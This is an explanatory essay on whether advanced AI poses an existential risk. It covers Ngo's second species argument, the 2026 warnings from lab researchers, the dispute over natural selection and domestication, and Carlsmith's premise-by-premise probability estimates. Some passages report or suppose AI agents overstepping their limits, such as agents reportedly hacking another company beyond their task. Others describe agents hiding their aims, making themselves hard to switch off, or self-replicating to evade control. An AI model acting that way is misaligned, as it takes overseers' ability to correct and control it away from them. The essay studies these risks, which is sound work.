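# Does advanced AI pose an existential risk? The "second species" argument, its critics, and how to act while they disagree

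## What is being claimed when AI is called an existential risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Some people who build these systems take the possibility very seriously. Others who know the technology well think the case for it fails, though they disagree about where it fails. Part of the difficulty is that researchers, companies and newspapers use the same few words in different senses.

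Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs about as well as humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skills among those tasks. These skills matter because a machine that was good only at calculation would have no obvious way to outmanoeuvre a government. AlphaZero, a Google program, taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and surpassed human players within hours, but it was neither an AGI nor a superintelligence because it could only play board games.

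An agent is a system that makes plans and acts on the world to bring about some outcome. A program that translates a letter is hardly an agent. The bots that some companies set up in 2026 come much closer. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes bots that do market research, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, with some errors.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. If a company tells an agent to cut delivery costs and it starts forging safety certificates, the agent is misaligned, even if it is very competent and has no malice. In the summer of 2026, the L.A. Times reports, some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem OpenAI had set, though OpenAI had not asked for the break-in.

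### Disaster, disempowerment and extinction

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Suppose AI agents cut off a whole continent's power and water, and several million people die before engineers restore them. This might be the worst disaster in living memory, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and went on governing themselves.

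Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. For example, AI systems might come to run the economy, the armed forces and the public administration. People could all survive and live in some comfort, but no vote, strike or revolt could ever change what the systems did. It is debatable whether disempowerment is always an existential catastrophe. If benevolent machines looked after people for ever, humanity might keep many of its prospects, or it might have lost the most important one.

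Extinction is the hardest of the three claims to establish, because it requires that no group of survivors recovers anywhere. A person can expect disasters from AI and still doubt that it will cause extinction, which is roughly the position of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author. According to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he told Business Insider that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but that he saw no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears.

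Researchers use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore disagree a good deal.

An AI catastrophe could be sudden or gradual. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt and overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's institutions until they fail.

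### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, found the existing arguments for existential risk unsatisfying. The early ones had become less relevant to modern machine learning, and the later ones were scattered and brief. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) he tried to assemble the most compelling version he could, and he named it the "second species" argument. Human beings control the world to a greater extent than any other species, he reasoned, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If AI systems become better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and do not want to obey, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The comparison with a species is itself disputed, but Ngo also stated the argument without it, as four premises:

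1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals. The AIs will aim at outcomes that people would not want, and will pursue them at the expense of what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo hedged all of this. He called the argument plausible and claimed there was a "significant chance", which he did not quantify, that the four premises would come true if nobody made a concerted effort to prevent that. He added that many of his arguments would lose their relevance if the field moved away from machine learning, in which systems acquire their behaviour from data or experience rather than from rules written by a programmer.

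The argument concludes only that AIs gain control, which is disempowerment. Getting from there to extinction requires a reason why systems that already had control would kill people or let them die. The L.A. Times reports one suggestion, that a future system might treat the removal of humans as a necessary means to some other end. A critic can accept that AIs would gain control and still ask for more evidence before believing that they would cause extinction.

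The four premises don't cover people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Axios separates two broad paths to catastrophe, one in which humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon and another in which they lose control of it. If a terrorist group asks an AI model to help it design a transmissible virus, and the model helps, the group intends the harm and the model has pursued no large-scale goal of its own. Misuse could still end in an existential catastrophe, and not only through weapons. A government might use AI for surveillance and indoctrination on such a scale that a repressive worldwide regime became permanent.

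The two dangers overlap, since a system beyond human control might use biological weapons, but they need different remedies. Restricting who may use a model can keep criminals from getting dangerous help, but it does little to restrain a model that has escaped its overseers. Better alignment can help keep a model under human control, but a would-be tyrant could still use a perfectly obedient one.

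### From Butler to the 2023 statement

The conclusion of the second species argument is much older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, using evolution as his model, wrote in "Darwin among the Machines" that it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in 1951 in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing wrote that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control.

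Neither man explained in any detail how machines might pull so far ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good did so in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could presumably design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

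Good did not call for action. Bostrom devoted a book to the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre humans whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and that it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. He thought it would be safe only if its values put it "fundamentally on our side". By 2015, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had publicly expressed concern.

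In May 2023 industry leaders expressed the same concern by signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a research and advocacy non-profit, wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the hundreds of signatories.

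David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single sentence, hoping that brevity would draw a broader consensus. It did, but the sentence leaves out how AI would cause extinction, how likely this is and when it might happen. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to engineer a pandemic could sign it, and so could someone who accepted all four of Ngo's premises. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts thought the danger worth the world's attention, but weak evidence that they agreed with the second species argument.

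### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, the L.A. Times reports.

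Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, took the unusual step of agreeing with Coxon in public. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) that he put the chance of that outcome in the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that several others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI followed.

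These people did not all make the same claim. Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable systems, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of disempowerment, with mass death as a possible consequence. He expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and added that "most people could die" if this happened, Mint reported in *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, nevertheless counted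 him among those who backed the extinction warning.

Christiano's reasons follow Ngo's premises fairly closely. He expects AI systems to automate AI research, possibly within months and possibly only after several years, and he thinks this could set off an intelligence explosion. He also worries about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and not others. In theory, he said, it could motivate agents to undermine human control, seek power and conceal their actions.

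The warnings were all about future systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Both men were forecasting the risk from successors that might emerge from self-improvement, so their forecasts are hard to check against the behaviour of today's models.

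Some observers doubted the motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were approaching stock market listings. The L.A. Times reports a related suspicion that established companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. This explanation fits official company statements better than it fits Coxon, who had given up his job and called both firms irresponsible. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In its prospectus that month, it acknowledged that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable hazard there.

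### Which premise the critics reject

Some critics reject the first premise because they doubt that anyone will soon build AIs much more intelligent than humans. In 2023 some researchers dismissed the whole subject as science fiction for this reason. Critics of the second premise accept that very capable systems are coming but expect them to remain tools that carry out the task at hand and have no large-scale goals. Some critics of the third premise expect developers to keep the goals of AI agents close to what people intend. The computer scientist Yann LeCun also disputes this premise, arguing that even a superintelligent machine would have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programmed it to. The optimists the L.A. Times describes reject the fourth premise because they think any AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, and because people fix problems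 as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K computer bug.

These objections are independent, so evidence against one may not weaken the others. An AI system that clearly pursued long-term goals would be evidence against the view that AI systems will only be tools, but it would not show that the system could take control from anyone.

Other critics object to the response without disputing the premises. The security experts in Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argue that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has criticised the attention given to the risk of AI agency, especially when it comes from people who have put billions of dollars into AI companies. Human Rights Watch is among those who want scientists to concentrate on the harms AI is already known to cause.

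## Is a smarter-than-human machine like a new species?

Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals on Earth, and the fate of many wild species depends on what people decide. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, attribute this position to intelligence, particularly the collective intelligence of people who work and learn together. Strength and speed do not explain it. Boudry and Friederich later criticise one argument for AI risk, but they start from the same fact as people who compare AI to a new species.

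### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of humans and gorillas diverged only about 10 million years ago, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on human goodwill.

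Bostrom made a similar point about chimpanzees, which had reasons to switch humanity off but never did. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes his explanation that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this. Ngo's version is more careful because it depends on the particular tasks by which people keep control, not on intelligence in general.

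In January 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often says something like this: AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. Another version is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He admitted that the argument was "very far from airtight logic". If there is time, he may add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflict with human interests, a claim that contains most of what a critic would dispute.

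Carlsmith also regretted how much the comparison leaves out, including the possibility that a new species might be a fellow creature as well as a competitor. He wrote about a diver who befriended an octopus, and about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until one of them killed and ate him. Carlsmith thought Treadwell was right to approach the bears with care and respect, but the bears did not reciprocate, and an AI might not either.

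Geoffrey Hinton now takes the comparison literally. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton said at a talk in New York that people were making new beings, that these would become much more intelligent than humans, and that nobody was putting much effort into making them care about us. He repeated the warning on the BBC in September: "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us." According to ZME Science, he had earlier asked how many examples anyone knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

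Gary Marcus replied to the New York talk within days. He wrote that researchers who build language models are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of actual beings, not beings themselves. Marcus could be right without the risk becoming much less urgent, contrary to what Lichtenberg thinks, because he was denying that a model experiences anything, and a system could seize a power grid without doing so. Carlsmith also warns against confusing sentience with the kind of agency that might kill people. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to read human motives into a model just because it writes like a human.

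### What a single case can support

All these versions argue by analogy from one case. Humans became far more capable than other species, and those species lost control of their fate, so humans might lose control of theirs if something more capable appeared. One such case is a good reason to investigate the danger in advance, but we can't estimate from it whether the chance of losing control is 10% or 90%.

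Humans' effect on other animals shows that a species can lose control of its future without a war, and without anyone intending it. When people and wild animals need the same land, people usually get it. This comparison is reason enough for caution about building something that might have the kind of power over humans that humans have over gorillas, but it can't provide a probability. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hinton as calling a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

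The case is also better evidence for disempowerment than for extinction. Early humans drove several species of very large animals to extinction, but gorillas and chimpanzees have survived, with no say in what happens to them.

Intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked, even among animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that they have dominated moths in any sense. Calculators are better than any human at arithmetic, but they don't dominate anyone. Proponents of the argument therefore need to specify which abilities lead to control, because "intelligence" is too broad.

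### Intelligence or culture?

A plausible answer is that humans dominate through culture and cooperation more than through individual intelligence. People communicate what they learn and store it in tools, books and institutions. A person alone in a rainforest, without tools or anyone to tell her which plants are poisonous, may be no better placed to survive than a gorilla. Gorillas can't compete with people who have chainsaws, maps and land registries, and no single person could have invented all three. On this view, a machine more intelligent than any individual would still have to compete with the accumulated knowledge of billions of people.

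The reply is that AI systems can also accumulate knowledge, and may do it faster. A surgeon needs years to pass on her skill, but a company can copy a trained model in very little time. Developers also borrow improvements from one another's systems. And language models build on existing human knowledge, because they learn from a large part of what people have written down.

Hinton expects such systems to go well beyond what people have written. The Go program AlphaGo began by imitating expert players and became much stronger than they were once it generated its own training data. He thinks language models could do something similar by reasoning from their own beliefs, finding contradictions and correcting them. This is most plausible in mathematics, where a program can check its own proofs. A model that finds a contradiction in its beliefs about an economy or a virus still needs evidence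 from the world to tell which belief is false.

The culture objection therefore works against the simplest version of the argument, in which one machine prevails because it is cleverer than any one person. It is much weaker against Ngo's version, which already attributes human control to coordination and technology. Culture also gives people an advantage that gorillas lacked, since people have institutions and can discuss the danger and prepare for it before such machines exist.

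### How a machine differs from an animal

Natural selection gave humans drives to survive, acquire resources and dominate rivals. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that AI systems would lack such drives because they would not be products of natural selection. Taken alone, this difference makes AI safer than a new species, but how much safer depends on whether survival and resources would still be useful for an AI system's other goals.

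The speed at which AI can reproduce makes it more dangerous. A human generation lasts decades, while creating a new AI system may only require copying some files and making a few changes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. People currently decide which systems to copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by itself. But if people lost that control, they would have very little time to regain it.

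AI systems from rival companies might have little in common, so they might not form a single side in a conflict, as the word "species" suggests they would. Copies of a single model might have a lot in common, perhaps more than any two humans do. Humans have never been united, but that did not help gorillas, because every human faction wanted land. Divisions among AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems were on people's side, so how united they are does not by itself make AI safer or more dangerous.

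AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, whereas humans never needed gorillas to survive. This makes AI safer for as long as the dependence lasts. But people can also come to depend on AI. Hendrycks describes agents that make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems so that they are harder to switch off.

An AI system trained on human books and conversations will understand people far better than a bear does, and it may absorb their vices as well as some of their values. Hinton asked whether any parent would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Carlsmith adds that AIs will wear "human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and the AIs may have incentives to seem more human than they are. Treadwell misjudged bears even though they did not look human, and people may find it harder to stay wary of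 a system that is funny, polite and apparently fond of them.

The most important difference is that humans choose which AI systems to build. Carlsmith, who compares AIs to approaching aliens, concedes that "we get to build the aliens in question". Gorillas had no influence over what humans would want. If developers can recognise dangerous systems and discard them, AI could be much safer than any species that evolved on its own. Hendrycks doubts that competition will leave developers free to discard such systems.

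### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution applies to AI whether or not anyone thinks of AI as alive. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which has three conditions:

- individuals in a population differ from one another;
- some of them survive and reproduce more than others because of those differences;
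- their offspring inherit the differences.

AI systems arguably meet all three. Companies build many models, drop the less successful ones and carry features of the successful ones into the next generation. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

He illustrates this with a story in which companies give their agents open-ended goals, such as designing next year's car, along with some constraints. A scrupulous company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it generally does better, and firms that refuse to use such agents fall behind their competitors. Meanwhile, managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking, and competition ends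 up putting dishonest agents in charge without anyone intending it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word "selfish" unusually broadly, to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems counts as selfish if those systems happen to be harder for humans to interpret, even if it is only doing what its users asked. This broad definition makes it easier to show that competition favours selfish AIs, but harder to infer that those AIs will want to dominate anyone.

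Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they reply that dog breeding meets them too. Breeding has produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Selection reliably favours selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks's premises establish only selection in a wider sense that includes breeding, so Boudry and Friederich think his conclusion does not follow.

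Their alternative model is domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. They also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals because engineers can make large, deliberate changes, while changes in nature are mostly small and random. Engineers also copy improvements from unrelated systems, so lines of descent are less distinct. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide what to release.

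Domestication can produce dangerous animals too. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. Whether the result is safe depends on what the breeders want, so Boudry and Friederich have to show that competition won't make companies want the wrong things. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive markets as customers and regulators demanded safety.

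These precedents are less reassuring than the example of dogs, because engineers understood how aircraft and reactors worked, whereas AI developers can't see clearly how their systems produce their results. Boudry and Friederich answer that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics. But they mention that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties, and a potato variety is easier to withdraw than a widely copied AI system.

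Hendrycks also suggests that an intelligent AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to an argument about evolution, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks training could produce selfish aims in some other way, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly accept is possible.

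In 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) reopened the dispute with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. It argues that the comparison with domestication is too comforting. Farmers selected animals and crops for traits like the taste of their milk or the size of their stalks, which didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and humans control animals because they have more of it.

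Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers now play far better than grandmasters but have not become any harder to control. This shows that skill at one game does not bring a desire to dominate, but the example is weak because the dispute is about general agents that understand their own situation. A chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, as Boudry himself notes in a paper with Friederich.

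Boudry is more convincing about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues object that once a company publishes a model, users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify it, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers were still breeding crops even though they had no central plan. Criminals who select AIs for criminal purposes may do great harm, but he attributes that harm to human intentions, not blind evolution. He makes the same argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite themselves over many generations. An agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on programming tests, which people chose.

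Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision. Attempts to wipe them out could favour the systems best at evading control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal. He thinks some systems will plausibly go feral one day, by accident or through malice, but denies that current techniques are bringing us close to that. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

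They also disagree about how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. In a footnote he allows that humans are an exception, since they exterminated several large animals, and the second species argument rests on this exception. He answers that those animals had no defenders, whereas people would have friendly AIs to fight the feral ones. That is reasonable if the friendly AIs really are friendly and are about as capable as the feral ones.

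### What remains to be argued

We already know that humans had their own goals, that these goals clashed with the needs of gorillas and other animals, and that humans were able to get their way. A machine that people design and train, and can decline to release, might differ in all three respects. Without the comparison, its defenders have to argue separately for Ngo's premises about agency, conflicting goals and control. They also need evidence for his first premise, because the comparison is based on the assumption that more intelligent machines will arrive.

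## How does the argument run step by step, and how probable does it come out?

An argument in steps can give a probability if someone estimates each step, which a comparison with gorillas can't. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His argument is close to Ngo's, but he divides it into six premises, gives each a probability, and sets a deadline of 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

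He covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He thinks other accidents are easier to contain, because a capable system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't adapt to resist the cleanup. He leaves misuse by terrorists or governments out of the estimate.

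### Which systems count

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Excelling at a few of these tasks may be enough, so the system doesn't have to be an AGI.

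A system with agentic planning is an agent that bases its plans on a model of the world. AlphaGo qualifies because it plans its moves with a model of the game. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it chose the words to advance some objective.

Strategic awareness requires a model broad enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the physical world. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo isn't strategically aware because it models only a Go board.

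Advanced capability makes a system's power-seeking worth worrying about, while planning and awareness would let it see that power is useful. Carlsmith does not assume that the system has long-term goals or is a single program. He admits that loose concepts like these are among the most likely places for his argument to go wrong.

### Six premises and a product

The argument runs as follows, with his original estimate after each premise. By 2070:

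1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, between them, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
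5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The premise about difficulty concerns only how a system behaves in the situations it will actually meet, under whatever limits and monitoring people impose. Carlsmith thought that building a system that behaves well in those situations might be a good deal easier than building one that would never seek power under any circumstances, which he expected to be very hard. He also expected tests to expose many problems before release, unless the system hid them.

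Each percentage is the probability of a premise if the earlier ones are true. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses control in a world where misaligned systems are already in use and have caused about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. A 60% chance of recovery from there may even seem too high.

Because the estimates are conditional in this way, he could multiply them:

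0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith asked readers to hold this often-quoted 5% very lightly. When he put low and high values into all six premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind that day. He also mentioned two general doubts. The story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and such stories are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

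In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no reason there and left the six original figures in place. Modest increases in those figures would be enough to double the result. If the first five each rise by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the product is 10%.

### How far two premises can move the result

Given the progress in AI since 2021, someone might now be certain of Carlsmith's first two premises, that the systems he describes are coming and that people will want them. Companies are spending large sums on agents, though Carlsmith meant something narrower than the agents now on sale. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping his other four figures gives 9.9%, only about double his original answer.

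This calculation probably understates the effect of an early arrival. When he estimated how hard it would be to build systems that don't seek power, Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems come much sooner, researchers will have had less time, and the estimates for the later steps should rise too.

The premises about difficulty and disempowerment leave more room for disagreement. Carlsmith gave 40% for each. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave 75% and 80%, and those two changes alone raise the product to 19%. Among other reviewers, Ben Garfinkel gave 15% for difficulty and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 20% for disempowerment. Using these two figures instead lowers the product to 1%.

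Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the premise about difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. He gave a 75% chance that the technology would arrive, which is higher than Carlsmith's own figure.

This makes the overall probability hard to estimate by watching AI improve. Benchmarks and sales figures are evidence about whether capable agents are coming, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could correct a trillion-dollar failure before it became permanent, because nobody has ever had to correct one.

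### What superforecasters made of the same premises

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of the six premises from 21 of them, who worked separately. The reviewers then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, other superforecasters joined in, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the project.

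The table gives the group's median for each premise beside his original figure. Each running product shows the chance that all the premises up to that point are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Much harder to build without unintended power-seeking | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
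| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's. That figure comes from a separate question, while the 0.2% in the table is the product of their median estimates for each premise. The two can differ because the forecaster with the median estimate on one premise may not have the median estimate on the next.

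The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the claims in the first half of the argument, which are that the systems would be feasible, that people would want them and that safe ones would be much harder to build. Their figures imply about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned AI by 2070, not far below his 14%.

Most of the difference comes from the next two steps. They put disempowerment at an eighth of his estimate, and they were much less sure that it would be an existential catastrophe. If we keep their first four figures and use his for these two, the product rises from 0.2% to 4%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether humanity would recover, and less about whether something would go badly wrong.

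The 40% for the final premise is partly a judgement about values, since people can agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not adopting their number. He said the project had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that the written arguments in the reviews had not moved him much.

On a broader question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would end or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They thought AGI by 2070 was only 40% likely, so these answers imply a risk of about 2.4% by that route. This is compatible with their 1% estimate, since the broader question covers another 130 years, but the deadline and wording clearly matter.

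### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was far too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix, with three premises: the systems become feasible, they are much harder to build safely than unsafely, and the unsafe ones disempower people on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith had given these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his remaining hope was that AGI might take longer than he expected.

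He suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for what his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". The worry is about the numbers people multiply. The multiplication itself is valid, because the chance of A and B both happening always equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A.

People don't like to sound overconfident, so they rarely give a step more than 90%. Someone who thought catastrophe almost certain but gave each premise 90% would get 73% from an argument with three premises, 53% from one with six and 35% from one with ten. The estimate falls as the number of premises grows, even without any new evidence.

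It is also hard to judge a premise while imagining that the earlier ones have already come true. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careless about AI. In a careless world, each of two successive safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and in a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives a 25% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 41%, because one failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which makes the other failure more likely.

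Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that could happen without every premise being true. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this and said that his product is strictly a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, but he thought these other routes added only a percentage point or two. Lifland's six probabilities multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%.

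Lifland also objected to the framing. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a position in which catastrophe is very unlikely, as a board game player looks for a position from which she can expect to win. Avoiding one disaster is not enough if somebody else can cause the next. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes control, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64%. A reader who pictures only a typical developer will therefore underestimate the risk.

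The premises already allow for this, because they are about what some systems do in aggregate, but Lifland argues that readers may forget it when they choose a probability. Carlsmith agreed that safety depends on nobody deploying a system that disempowers humanity. He objected that aiming for a good future in general would bring in many other subjects, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

The opposite error is to pack too much into one estimate, since people may then overlook how much has to happen. For AI systems to disempower humanity permanently, they must gain a decisive advantage over people, any friendly AI systems must fail to stop them, and their control must last. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 34%, which is close to Carlsmith's 40% for the whole premise. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is under 13%.

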